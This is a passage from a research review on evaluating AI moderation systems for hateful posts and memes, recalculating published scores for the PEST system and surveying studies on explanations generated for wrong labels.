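The *e-ViL* rule gives no credit for an explanation of a wrong answer, while similarity measures give considerable credit. *Uni-NLX* (2023), a paper on models that explain their answers about images, reports "filtered" scores, which cover only explanations of correct answers, and "unfiltered" scores, which cover all explanations. These correspond to the correct-only score and the pipeline score, with the share of correct answers in place of recall.

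Published scores of both kinds allow an estimate of v_m for the measure used. *NLX-GPT* (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022) reports a ROUGE-L score of 51.5 for explanations of correct answers and 48.7 for all explanations, with 83.07% of the answers correct. If both scores come from the same outputs, explanations of wrong answers must have averaged (48.7 − 0.8307 × 51.5) / 0.1693, or about 35, which is roughly two thirds of the score for explanations of correct answers. Under the *e-ViL* rule, the overall score would have been 42.8 instead of 48.7.

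Some of that credit may be deserved, since an answer that doesn't match the answer key can still be nearly right. But similarity measures also give credit to text that has almost nothing to do with the item. Ambsdorf trained a generator that saw only the answer, without the question or the image. The task was to say whether a picture supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. With only three possible answers, the generator learned stock sentences such as "A man is a person." Its BERTScore was 75.0, compared with 81.6 for the full model. It did much worse on METEOR, which counts matching words, including synonyms and words with the same stem, scoring 8.75 against 19.24.

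However, METEOR isn't always that sensitive. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) tests explanations of how two sentences relate and varies the generator's input. When the generator received only one of the two sentences, METEOR was 0.233, barely below the 0.245 with the full input. BERTScore stayed between 0.865 and 0.888 under all conditions tested.

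If a measure gives wrong-label explanations an average of 0.35 in the worked example, the pipeline score rises from 0.56 to 0.63 and the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03. So the objection is correct about the numbers papers report. But an explanation that calls a slur a friendly joke isn't half as useful to a moderator as a correct one just because half the words match. A small gap may just mean that the similarity measure is bad at detecting false explanations. This problem affects interventions less, because a missed post gets no reply and there is no text to compare.

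### Errors on posts that are easy to explain

The worked example assumes that missed posts are harder to write about than caught ones, but the evidence for this from *HateDay* is mixed. Tweets on which the annotators disagreed were overrepresented among the misses, which suggests that classifiers have trouble with the same posts as people. But tweets about politics were also overrepresented among the misses in 10 of the 12 samples, and academic datasets contain relatively little political hate. An example the paper gives of political hate is a tweet that translates as "Greens are vermin". A generator could easily explain what is wrong with that, but a classifier trained mostly on racial and religious hate might well miss it.

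If the missed posts are the easy ones, the gold-conditioned score rises above the correct-only score, but the pipeline score is still the lowest. With q_m at 0.80 instead of 0.50, the gold-conditioned score is 0.72, the correct-only score is 0.70, and the pipeline score stays at 0.56. The gap between the gold-conditioned and pipeline scores widens to 0.16 because the generator would have written better texts for the missed posts if it had been given the correct labels. If the missed posts are so hard that the generator would average only 0.20 on them, the gap falls to 0.04. The classifier's mistakes then do little extra damage, because the generator would have handled most of those posts badly even with the correct labels.

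### When the gap is zero or reversed

The gap on harmful posts is zero if the classifier misses none of them or if q_m equals v_m. The two are equal if the generator writes about every post and ignores the label it receives, because correcting the label wouldn't change its text. They are also equal if the pipeline writes nothing about the missed posts and the generator would fail completely on them even with the correct label.

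The pipeline scores higher than the gold-conditioned test when v_m is greater than q_m, which can happen if a bad reply is worse than silence. Chung and colleagues report that some studies found counterspeech effective, while others found that it can backfire and encourage more hate. If replies to the missed posts did more harm than good and averaged −0.20, the gold-conditioned score would be 0.52, below the pipeline's 0.56, because the classifier's misses would have prevented those replies.

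A platform can also raise v_m by having a moderator reply to missed posts after users report them. If those replies average 0.60, the combined system scores 0.68 on harmful posts, compared with 0.66 for the generator with gold labels. This would not help the 4,950 people who received unwarranted replies.

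## A hateful-meme study recalculated

Rizwan and colleagues built PEST, their meme-moderation system, to work without a known label. It classifies each meme as hateful or not, explains the classification and, if the meme is classified as hateful, generates an intervention. But the published intervention scores appear to cover only the hateful memes that PEST flagged correctly. The paper contains enough figures to estimate how many memes are missing from those scores, and including the hateful memes that PEST missed changes which model scores best.

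### The complaint about known labels

Rizwan and colleagues point out that most research on hateful memes covers only classification, and that the few studies of explanation or intervention treat their task in isolation. They also object that "these systems are evaluated by knowing that the meme is hateful". PEST is meant to intervene before a meme is posted, when no user can have reported it, so the system has to produce the label itself.

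The complaint is accurate for the work that PEST builds on, since Hee and colleagues, Jha and colleagues, and Adak and colleagues all tested their generators only on harmful memes. But "always" is an overstatement, because the model of Kmainasi and colleagues predicts its own labels and was tested on harmless memes too, although it doesn't write interventions. According to Rizwan and colleagues, no earlier system produced labels, explanations and interventions, and no earlier dataset had all three for the same memes.

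### How PEST works

PEST uses small models to prepare examples and a large model to moderate new memes:

1. The researchers train several copies of PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. One learns to write captions from 5,828 memes, and another learns to explain a meme when given its gold label. Two more learn from 299 harmful memes, first to reason about the harm and then to write an intervention.
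2. The small models annotate a store of old memes whose labels are already known. Every old meme gets a caption and an explanation, but only hateful ones get an intervention. For one of the two collections in the study, the explanations come from people instead.
3. When a new meme arrives, PEST computes an embedding of it and retrieves the two, four or eight most similar memes from the store.
4. A large model receives these examples with their labels and all their texts. It also receives the new meme, with only a caption.
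5. The large model produces a label and an explanation for the new meme, and an intervention if its label is "hateful".

The method doesn't change the large model's parameters, so it also works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. Rizwan and colleagues tried it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and two open models, Intern-VL3 and Pixtral.

Training the explanation model required explanations of harmless memes, but the dataset of Hee and colleagues has explanations only for hateful ones. The researchers therefore wrote 5,388 explanations for harmless memes and added them to the dataset.

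### The two test sets

The first test set, FHM, has 983 memes from Facebook's hateful-meme collection, 485 hateful and 498 harmless. The catalogue entry *Hateful Memes Dataset* lists 1,000 test images for the original collection, so 17 are missing here. The entry also mentions "confounders", harmless memes that share a picture or a caption with a hateful one, much as the two bicycle posts share an opening. These make the collection harder to classify. The second test set, MAMI, concerns hatred of women and has 945 memes, 478 misogynistic and 467 not.

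Both collections already had labels. Six researchers with experience in the field added the reference explanations and interventions, following the guidelines of the earlier projects. Two people then checked each item independently. They agreed that more than 94% were accurate, and the team rewrote the roughly 2% that both rejected.

This design avoids two of the three practices described earlier. The large model doesn't receive the test meme's label, and about half of the test memes are harmless. The third practice, correct-only scoring, appears in the intervention results.

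### The published results

The table gives the results with eight examples. Similarity is the embedding-based kind, with a maximum of 1.

| | GPT-4o | Intern-VL3 | Pixtral | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, FHM | 80.3% | 71.4% | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy, MAMI | 89.1% | 75.3% | 75.4% | 83.6% |
| Explanation similarity, FHM | 0.679 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.417 |
| Explanation similarity, MAMI | 0.654 | 0.557 | 0.550 | 0.361 |
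| Intervention similarity, FHM | 0.563 | 0.777 | 0.774 | 0.689 |
| Intervention similarity, MAMI | 0.693 | 0.843 | 0.849 | 0.730 |

GPT-4o is the best classifier by a wide margin. PEST probably contributes to this result, because two earlier methods that also used GPT-4o reached only 73.4% and 70.2% on FHM. The open models classify slightly worse than the best earlier systems that didn't use GPT-4o.

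For interventions the order is reversed, and both open models easily beat GPT-4o. Style may be one reason. An analysis of the wording found that GPT-4o's interventions tend to use words such as "promote" and "understanding", whereas Intern-VL3's more often contain "restricted", "inappropriate" and "offend". Rizwan and colleagues concluded that the open models' more negative tone is closer to the reference texts. Similarity scores can depend heavily on such word choices and tone. MemeSense, Adak and colleagues' system, scored 0.78 on its own memes with text but 0.31 on Jha and colleagues' bullying memes, for which other writers wrote the references. GPT-4o's lower score therefore doesn't prove that its interventions are less suitable.

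### Which interventions the scores cover

Each intervention score is listed with a number called "support", which usually means the number of items used to calculate the score. For GPT-4o on FHM, it is 409, although the test set has 485 hateful memes. The most likely explanation is that 409 is the number of hateful memes that GPT-4o correctly identified.

The paper's other figures make it possible to check this. GPT-4o labelled 80.26% of the 983 memes correctly, or 789. If 409 of those were hateful, the other 380 were harmless. GPT-4o must then have missed 76 of the 485 hateful memes and raised false alarms on 118 of the 498 harmless ones.

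These counts imply an F1 of 80.8% for the hateful class and 79.7% for the harmless class. The average of the two, called macro-F1, is 80.25%, exactly the figure the paper reports.

The same calculation for all three models, again with eight examples, gives:

| Test set and model | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Macro-F1 from these counts | Reported macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHM, GPT-4o | 409 | 76 | 118 | 80.25 | 80.25 |
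| FHM, Pixtral | 330 | 155 | 115 | 72.45 | 72.45 |
| FHM, Intern-VL3 | 252 | 233 | 48 | 70.21 | 70.33 |
| MAMI, GPT-4o | 446 | 32 | 71 | 89.07 | 89.07 |
| MAMI, Pixtral | 418 | 60 | 172 | 75.03 | 74.99 |
| MAMI, Intern-VL3 | 385 | 93 | 140 | 75.25 | 75.25 |

The main results cover 18 combinations of model, test set and number of examples. The calculated macro-F1 matches the reported value to two decimal places in 14 of them and differs by at most 0.12 points in the other four.

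The reported scores fit much better if support counts only the hateful memes the model caught than if it counts every meme the model flagged, including false alarms. Pixtral with two examples on MAMI has a support of 437 and a reported macro-F1 of 65.88. The calculation gives 65.88 if 437 is the number of hateful memes caught, and 67.90 if it is the number of all memes flagged.

The small discrepancies have possible explanations too. Pixtral's result on MAMI with eight examples would fit exactly if one harmless meme was missing from the test. Intern-VL3's result on FHM would fit if the model caught 257 hateful memes and five of them had no usable intervention to score. Both explanations are guesses, and the whole reconstruction is an inference from published figures. Rizwan and colleagues have announced the release of their data and code on GitHub, and the scoring script would show which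 memes the averages include.

If the inference is right, GPT-4o wrote 409 + 118 = 527 interventions on FHM, of which 118 (about 22%) were for harmless memes and don't affect the intervention score. The share is 26% for Pixtral and 16% for Intern-VL3. Leaving these interventions out is understandable, since harmless memes have no reference interventions, but it makes the published figure a correct-only score even though the system ran without the gold label.

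### Counting the misses

The same figures give a rough pipeline score for hateful memes, in which each missed meme counts as zero. The score is the published similarity multiplied by the number of memes it covers, then divided by 485, the number of hateful memes in FHM.

Intern-VL3's highest intervention score on FHM comes from a version of PEST that retrieves its eight examples with BLIP, another embedding model. The recalculation for that version is:

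| Model | Published similarity | Hateful memes covered | Similarity over all 485 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-VL3 | 0.788 | 248 | 0.40 |
| Pixtral | 0.771 | 329 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.576 | 402 | 0.48 |

Intern-VL3 drops from first to last. Its interventions closely match the references, but it writes them for only about half of the hateful memes. GPT-4o loses only 0.10 because it catches 83% of them. The recalculated order is the same with the other two retrieval models Rizwan and colleagues tried. Intern-VL3's counts fit a little less well here too, but the effect is small. If it really caught 254 memes and the six extra interventions were as good as the rest, its score would be 0.41.

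Intern-VL3 stays below GPT-4o unless each miss scores more than about 0.23 instead of zero. Zero could be considered too harsh, because even poor text gets some score on a similarity scale. But when Adak and colleagues asked a model for an intervention without examples or training, the results averaged between 0.15 and 0.35 on their three test sets, so 0.23 would score a missing intervention about as high as a weak one. To overtake Pixtral, Intern-VL3 would need about 0.72 per miss, which is close to the score of a good intervention.

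The recalculation also affects how many examples a developer would choose. In the main FHM results, Intern-VL3's published similarity rises steadily as the number of examples grows:

| Examples | Published similarity | Hateful memes covered | Similarity over all 485 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.580 | 341 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.701 | 324 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.777 | 252 | 0.40 |

Going from four examples to eight raises the interventions' average score, but the model intervenes on 72 fewer hateful memes. The three averages cover different sets of memes, so some of the improvement may come from losing difficult ones. That can't explain all of it, since even the total over 485 memes rises between two examples and four. A developer who looked only at the published score would pick eight examples, although four is better when misses are counted.

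On MAMI, the ranking of the models doesn't change. Pixtral's score falls from 0.849 to 0.74, Intern-VL3's from 0.843 to 0.68 and GPT-4o's from 0.693 to 0.65. All three models catch at least 80% of the misogynistic memes, so the recalculation lowers their scores less. Intern-VL3's lead over GPT-4o still shrinks from 0.15 to about 0.03.

### Counting the false alarms as well

The recalculated order on FHM is still not a ranking for a real platform, because it leaves out false alarms. Intern-VL3 raises far fewer than the others. With BLIP retrieval, it wrongly flags an inferred 46 of the 498 harmless memes, compared with 109 for Pixtral and 114 for GPT-4o.

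If only 1% of memes on a platform were hateful and these rates held, Intern-VL3 would raise about 9 false alarms for every hateful meme, Pixtral about 22 and GPT-4o about 23. If an unwarranted intervention does 2% as much harm as a perfect intervention does good, subtracting that harm from the scores above leaves 0.22 per hateful meme for Intern-VL3, 0.09 for Pixtral and 0.02 for GPT-4o. Intern-VL3 ranks first again, this time because it raises the fewest false alarms.

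The changeover comes when the harm of a false alarm is about 1% of the benefit of a perfect intervention. Nobody has measured the actual harm, and similarity to a reference is only a proxy for an intervention's benefit. But a platform choosing among the three models would need to know how often each one misses a hateful meme or raises a false alarm, and the published intervention averages don't show either.

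### Explanations of wrong decisions

The explanation scores seem to include misclassified memes. The researchers wrote reference explanations for both harmless and hateful test memes, and the results don't include the number of explanations scored. If the averages do cover every meme, GPT-4o's 0.679 on FHM is a pipeline score, which includes whatever credit the similarity measure gives to explanations of wrong labels.

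In an earlier version of the paper, Rizwan and colleagues measured the tone of the explanations with VADER, a program that rates text as positive, neutral or negative mainly from its words. On FHM, 95% of GPT-4o's explanations were negative when it correctly flagged a meme, and 89% when it raised a false alarm. Its explanations were positive 84% of the time when it correctly passed a meme, and 82% when it missed a hateful one. The tone therefore reflects the model's decision and reveals very little about whether that decision is right.

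The researchers also compared each explanation with the intervention for the same meme. In every combination of model and test set except GPT-4o on MAMI, five of the six, the two texts were more similar on false alarms than on correctly flagged memes. Rizwan and colleagues interpret this as the model working harder to justify its mistakes. Human ratings only partly support the pattern.

A simpler possible reason is that the explanation and the intervention make the same general accusation when a meme contains no insult to describe. If the meme is hateful, the explanation can describe the particular insult while the intervention appeals to a general rule about respect. For the friendly bicycle post, the explanation might be that it stereotypes northerners, and the intervention might ask the writer not to stereotype northerners. The two would match almost perfectly even though both were wrong.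 We can't tell from the measurements whether this or the researchers' interpretation is correct, but in either case a close match between explanation and intervention is not evidence that the meme is hateful.

### The baselines and the missing comparison

Rizwan and colleagues compare PEST's interventions with those of MemeSense. On FHM, MemeSense scores 0.689 and PEST scores 0.777 with Intern-VL3, but the two averages probably cover different memes. PEST's average covers 252 memes for Intern-VL3, 330 for Pixtral and 409 for GPT-4o. MemeSense has only one score, with no meme count given, so it can't have been tested on the same memes as all three models.

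If MemeSense's score covers all 485 hateful memes, it includes the ones that Intern-VL3 missed, which may be harder. It may also include MemeSense's own errors. Adak and colleagues examined 51 harmful memes without text and found that MemeSense called six of them safe to post. In five of the six, the error came from the first stage, which is supposed to identify the kind of harm. Such answers would lower MemeSense's average, whereas PEST's average excludes its misses.

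When misses count as zero, no version of PEST scores above 0.53 on FHM, so MemeSense would be ahead on hateful memes if its 0.689 covers all of them. That lead wouldn't make MemeSense the better system, because it was trained only on harmful memes and might well intervene on many of the 498 harmless ones. A fair test would run both systems on all 983 memes and report the interventions each one sends, including the unwarranted ones.

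A similar question applies to the explanation baseline, the model of Hee and colleagues, which scores 0.417 on FHM but was trained only to explain hateful memes. If its average includes the harmless memes, the model had to explain insults in memes that contained none, and part of PEST's large lead comes from that. If the average covers only hateful memes, the two systems were tested on different sets of memes.

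None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the correct label, because Rizwan and colleagues never ran the same generator with both gold and predicted labels. Their closest test was a check of the small explanation model, which received the gold label and scored 0.633 on 246 hateful memes. GPT-4o scored 0.679 on FHM without the label, but it is a much larger model and its test set also included harmless memes.

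The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Every example in PEST's prompt already includes a label, so the researchers could also fill in the correct one for the test meme and ask only for the explanation and intervention. On FHM, the most informative results for GPT-4o would come from the 76 hateful memes it missed and the 118 harmless ones it flagged, because the correct label would change its answer on those memes.

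## Experiments that replace correct inputs with predicted ones

Researchers can measure how much a model depends on a correct input by replacing it with a predicted one and leaving everything else unchanged. When they did this with posts about drug use and with pairs of sentences, accuracy fell. Studies of hate speech have used similar designs but have not made this replacement. The order of the steps also matters, because a model that explains before it decides can pass a mistake from the explanation to the label, as well as from the label to the explanation.

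### Highlighted passages in posts about drug use

In *Identifying Self-Disclosures of Use, Misuse and Addiction in Community-based Social Media Posts*, Yang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2023) studied posts from Reddit forums about opioids. Annotators sorted each post into one of six categories: medical use, misuse, addiction, recovery, relapse or not using. They also highlighted the shortest passage that justified their choice. The researchers trained two language models, T5-11B and DeBERTa, to predict the category from the post and the highlighted passage together.

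New posts don't come with highlighted passages, so the researchers also tested the trained models with substitutes. One was a passage chosen by another model, which read only the post and produced both a category and a passage. The other was a random sentence from the post. The table shows accuracy on 442 posts labelled by experts and 150 labelled by trained crowd workers. The last row comes from separate versions of the models, trained and tested without any passage.

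| Passage supplied | T5-11B, expert posts | T5-11B, crowd posts | DeBERTa, expert posts | DeBERTa, crowd posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' passage | 76.6% | 84.0% | 73.8% | 81.3% |
| Predicted passage | 70.3% | 78.0% | 70.3% | 78.0% |
| Random sentence | 69.6% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 67.9% |
| None | 71.4% | 80.9% | 67.6% | 74.0% |

T5-11B labelled about 28 fewer of the 442 expert posts correctly with predicted passages than with the annotators' passages. It labelled only about five fewer correctly than the version with no passages. According to the paper's summary, explanations significantly improve accuracy, but T5-11B improved from 71.4% to 76.6% only with the annotators' passages, which a working system wouldn't have.

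Predicted passages still helped DeBERTa, by 2.7 points on the expert posts and 4.0 on the crowd posts. However, the two models have exactly the same published accuracy with predicted passages on each test set. That is unlikely for such different models and may be a copying error, in which case the correct results for one of them could be quite different.

The annotators' passages probably help so much because they give away part of the answer. Yang and colleagues found words that refer to the category in only 5.6% of the passages for expert posts and 8% of those for crowd posts, but the choice of passage can also reveal the label. In one post, the writer asks whether it is safe to mix oxycodone with a few drinks, then says they didn't do it. The question suggests misuse, while the ending suggests no use. In 37% of cases, the researchers used the longest passage from an annotator who had voted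 for the winning category, so the passage shows which category won. This gives away the label indirectly, as does the filtering of conversations by Qian and colleagues.

Training may also explain some of the drop. The models were trained on annotators' passages, which nearly always supported the correct label, so little in their training taught them to discount a misleading passage. A model trained on predicted passages might rely on them less.

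A platform could use explanations the way GPT-4 did, because GPT-4's prompt included highlighted passages for 13 labelled example posts but not for the post being tested. Adding the passages to the examples raised GPT-4's accuracy on the expert posts from 55.4% to 63.2%, but GPT-3's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 61.1%.

### Counterspeech mistaken for hate

Someone who answers the insulting bicycle post with "It's wrong to say that northerners steal" repeats the insult to reject it. Philosophers call this mentioning words rather than using them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models that miss this distinction also mistake counterspeech for harmful content.

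The researchers asked three OpenAI models two separate questions about each text. The first was whether the text used harmful language or only mentioned it, and the second was whether the text was itself hateful or, in a parallel test, misinformation. The table covers only counterspeech, so every "harmful" answer to the second question is a false alarm.

| Model | False alarms where the first answer was wrong | False alarms where the first answer was right |
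|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 instruct | 33.0% | 19.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.3% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4 | 15.8% | 4.5% |

Gligorić and colleagues describe this as errors propagating from the first task to the second. The pattern fits that description, but the models never received their first answer when they answered the second question. Some replies may be confusing enough to cause both mistakes. To show that one error causes the other, the researchers would have to give the models a correct first answer in one run and a wrong one in another, then compare the results.

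A prompting experiment comes closer to this test by having GPT-4 decide whether a text used or mentioned harmful language before classifying it. The prompt also included a definition and some examples. False alarms on replies to hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements GPT-4 caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. For misinformation, false alarms fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. The intermediate step probably helps, but the examples alone reduced false alarms on replies to hate speech to 5.0%, and the instruction alone to 5.4%. The experiment also never gave GPT-4 the correct answer about whether the text used or mentioned harmful language, so it doesn't show how many false alarms would remain if that step were perfect.

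GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. This type of error is still worth testing for, because a pipeline that flags counterspeech as hateful will send a reprimand to the person who objected to the hate. The errors were also much more common for some groups than others. GPT-4 marked 12.2% of counterspeech about hatred of Jews as hateful, compared with 1.2% of counterspeech about hatred of women.

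### Finding the hateful lines before replying

Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, put detection and intervention in the same chat. They trained HIPPO, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on 36 English datasets rewritten as questions and answers, including the intervention dataset of Qian and colleagues. For that dataset, HIPPO is first given a numbered conversation and must list the posts that are hate speech, or answer "n/a" if there are none. It is then prompted for an intervention of at most 150 characters, and prompted twice more for alternatives.

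This is the order that a platform needs, but the training conversations contain the answers from the dataset, so HIPPO learns to write interventions with the correct line numbers already in its input. In use, the input would instead contain the line numbers HIPPO had just produced, including any wrong ones.

Edman and colleagues used this dataset only for training, so their test results don't show how well HIPPO intervenes after a mistake. The most similar task they tested was marking the toxic parts of a comment, where HIPPO scored 64.3 on an F1 measure of character overlap with the annotators' selections. Picking out whole posts is probably easier than finding exact phrases, but HIPPO is unlikely to get every post right.

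Because the format has two steps, researchers could easily ask for the intervention once after the correct line numbers and once after the ones HIPPO predicted, then compare the replies. Conversations without hate would be especially useful, because they would show whether HIPPO still writes a reprimand after correctly answering "n/a". The training data probably includes some of these already, since it has 16,628 examples from this dataset and Qian and colleagues found hate in only 15,016 conversations.

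### Explanations built to fit a label

The clearest evidence of what a generator does with a wrong label comes from language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used models that are very weak by current standards, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest. They are still useful because the researchers could see exactly which label each generator used.

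The NILE system used three generators, one for each label, each trained only on sentence pairs with that label. All three wrote an explanation for every new pair, so two of them always argued for a wrong label. *LIREx* (Zhao and Vydiswaran, 2020) gives an example in which families are queuing for an amusement-park ride in the first sentence and people are waiting to see a movie in the second. The correct label is contradiction. The entailment generator wrote, "People are waiting to see a movie at an amusement park." The first sentence gives no evidence of a movie, so the generator stated the conclusion as a fact. In another example, the explanation for the label "contradiction" was that a man playing the drums isn't playing a musical instrument.

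Training explains this behaviour. Each generator was trained only on pairs for which its label was correct, so it was never required to flag a label that didn't fit. It also learned the usual form of an explanation for that label, such as a denial for contradiction or an expression of doubt for neutral, and could produce that form for any pair of sentences, whether or not the content was true.

The alternative system, LIREx, does not give the generator the label. Another component receives each possible label and uses it only to mark the important words in the second sentence, and the generator writes its explanation from those words. In the amusement-park example, all three explanations were consistent with the facts. When the researchers gave the generator the label as well as the marked words, it again invented a fact to support entailment, this time that people waiting in line must be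 waiting to see a movie.

Zhao and Vydiswaran also measured how such explanations affect a classifier that takes them as input. They trained it with the most plausible explanation for each pair, then tested it with one chosen at random from the three. Accuracy fell from 91.5% to 85.6% with NILE's explanations, but only from 91.8% to 91.6% with LIREx's. The drop with NILE's occurred even though the classifier still had both sentences, and so had everything it needed to reject a false explanation.

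In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built a model that more closely resembles a moderation pipeline. A classifier chose a label, and a generator wrote an explanation that began with a label. That label was the gold one during training and the classifier's prediction during testing.

The classifier labelled 80 of the first 100 test items correctly. The researchers graded only the explanations for those 80 by hand, since they assumed that an explanation of a wrong label couldn't be correct. Even among these, only 34.68% of the explanations were correct. If the other 20 count as zero, the model gave both a correct label and a correct explanation for about 28 of the 100 items.

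The zeros are reasonable for measuring whether an explanation is correct, but they don't measure how convincing the wrong ones are. In one published example, the classifier overlooked that the people described were facing the camera and chose "neutral" instead of "entailment". The generator then gave a reason that would have been sound if that detail had been missing.

Camburu and colleagues also replaced human explanations with generated ones. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone, without the two sentences. It was right 96.83% of the time with human explanations, but at most 81.71% with generated ones. The 15-point gap reflects a difference in information as well as in writing quality. The human annotators had seen the correct label before they wrote, and their explanations usually revealed it, while the generator had to work out the relation between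 the sentences itself.

### From sentence pairs to posts

A moderation generator that receives a label and has only learned to justify correct labels is likely to behave in the same way. Many were trained on even narrower examples than NILE's generators, since every explanation in HatReD describes a hateful meme. The results for PEST are consistent with this, because the tone of its explanations followed its decisions whether they were right or wrong.

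The size of the drops doesn't carry over to moderation. A randomly chosen NILE explanation supports a wrong label two times out of three, but how often a moderation generator receives a wrong label depends on the classifier and the traffic. When harmful posts are rare, the rate can be higher than two in three, as with the invented classifier at 1% prevalence.

A generator can also invent more when it explains a post than when it explains a language-inference item. The two sentences in a language-inference item contain nearly all the evidence, and common knowledge is enough to decide whether drums are an instrument. The bicycle post doesn't state its insult outright, so a generator that has to explain an insult in the friendly version can always describe one as implied. Missed interventions have no counterpart in language inference, where the generator produces an explanation even when the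 label is wrong.

Newer models may be better at rejecting a label that doesn't fit. Even the older FLAN-T5 once rejected the label it was given, though wrongly. The studies described here don't show how often current models reject a classifier's false alarm, because none of them gave the same moderation generator both the gold label and a predicted one.

### Deciding before or after explaining

Camburu and colleagues also tested a possible remedy, which is to have the model write its explanation before it predicts a label. Accuracy fell from 83.96% to 81.59%, but the share of correct explanations rose from 34.68% to 49.8%. Adding an attention mechanism, which lets the generator focus on particular words in the sentences, raised that share to 64.27% with almost the same accuracy. The change in order may not account for all of this improvement, because the researchers selected the label-first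 model for its labelling accuracy and the explanation-first models for how well they predicted the words of human explanations.

Two recent papers on hateful memes compare giving a label directly with explaining first, using the same open vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Mei and colleagues trained it on labels alone, then asked it either to answer directly or to explain first. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, trained one version to give only the label and another to write an explanation followed by the label. The table shows macro-F1 on Facebook's hateful memes, the misogyny collection MAMI, and PrideMM, a collection of memes about LGBTQ+ Pride. It also includes the systems the two papers propose, ExPO-HM and ProKDA.

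| Study and method | Facebook memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, direct answer | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Mei and colleagues, explanation first | 74.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| Mei and colleagues, ExPO-HM | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| Xu and colleagues, direct answer | 75.2 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Xu and colleagues, explanation first | 70.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Xu and colleagues, ProKDA | 83.4 | 83.1 | 80.3 |

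Explaining first lowered the score in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 7.3 points. In the first study, this may be partly because the model was trained to give labels but not explanations. Xu and colleagues trained theirs to do both and still saw a drop, which they attribute to interference between the two tasks. A simpler contributing cause may be that standard training adds up the errors over all the words of the output, so a one-word label that follows a long explanation contributes little to the total. Camburu and colleagues noticed this imbalance in 2018 and reweighted the two tasks to correct for it.

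Mei and colleagues report that explaining first had mixed effects on the 7-billion-parameter model when it had not been trained on memes. Its score rose from 59.8 to 65.9 on the Facebook memes, barely changed on MAMI and fell from 65.2 to 59.4 on PrideMM. The effect of the order therefore depends on the model's training and on the memes.

ExPO-HM gives its explanation first and still scores higher than the direct answers. Its training adds a written moderation policy, practice at identifying the type of attack and the target before making yes-or-no decisions, and a reward for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. On the Facebook memes, these additions raised the score in steps from 74.5 to 75.8, 78.4 and finally 81.1. The paper doesn't compare this with a model that had the same training but answered directly, so the gain may come from the policy and the more detailed labels rather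 than from explaining first.

ProKDA separates the two tasks. Before training, GPT-4o writes background knowledge about each training meme, using its gold label, the group under attack and relevant text from Wikipedia. ProKDA's model first learns to produce this background and the label, then trains on yes-or-no answers alone, and finally trains further on memes it was unsure about. In the detection test, it is prompted only for a yes or no. Accuracy on the Facebook memes was 75.6% after training on yes-or-no answers alone, 81.9% when training on the background came first, and 83.5% with all three stages.

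The gold label doesn't compromise this test, because GPT-4o receives it only for training memes. A generator's tendency to fit its text to the label can help here, because a correct label steers it towards the right reading of an obscure meme. But it also means that a mislabelled training meme will come with a plausible justification for its wrong label.

Together, the two papers suggest that a model can get better at detecting hateful memes by learning why they are hateful, without having to write an explanation before each decision. ProKDA beats ExPO-HM by 0.8 to 2.3 points, but the systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the order of explanation and decision. Both papers compare explanations with human references only for hateful memes, so neither shows which order produces better explanations when a model wrongly flags a harmless meme.

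Explaining first doesn't make errors easy to spot either. Human raters judged that ExPO-HM's decision followed from its explanation in 100% of the cases they saw, compared with 96% for a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. But ExPO-HM still mislabels nearly a fifth of the Facebook memes, so its mistakes probably come with explanations that support them. Mei and colleagues also measured how uncertain the model was after writing its explanation, using entropy, which is 0 for complete certainty and about 0.69 for an even split between two answers. Entropy averaged 0.019 when ExPO-HM's decision was right and 0.048 when it was wrong. An entropy of 0.048 corresponds to roughly 99% confidence, so the model's confidence was almost always high even when a mistaken explanation had led to the wrong label.

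## How readers respond to explanations of wrong decisions

Two experiments from 2023 suggest that explanations defending a wrong label often mislead readers. In one, an argument that a harmless tweet was hateful made readers see the tweet as more hateful. In the other, people moderated posts with a model's explanations beside them, and on at least one post a wrong explanation made them less accurate than people who had no help.

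### Arguing both ways about the same tweets

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, took 100 tweets from HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each post. They randomly drew 25 tweets that no annotator had called hateful, 25 that one had, 25 that two had and 25 that all three had. By majority vote, 50 tweets were hateful and 50 harmless, and the annotators had disagreed on half of the 100.

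The researchers asked GPT-3 to explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not, so one of the two explanations always defended the wrong label. They also asked for step-by-step versions of both arguments and a neutral description of the tweet's context. Some readers saw one of these texts, some saw opposing arguments side by side, and some saw only the tweet. There were eight conditions, with three readers per tweet in each, or 2,400 in all. Readers scored the tweet's hatefulness from 1 to 5 and rated any explanation they saw on four qualities.

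The table shows the ratings of the short explanations.

| Explanation argues that the tweet is | Gold label | Fluency | Informativeness | Persuasiveness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Hateful | 3.85 | 3.75 | 3.60 | 3.70 |
| Hateful | Harmless | 3.91 | 3.65 | 3.37 | 3.49 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.03 | 3.14 |
| Harmless | Hateful | 3.04 | 2.59 | 2.33 | 2.35 |

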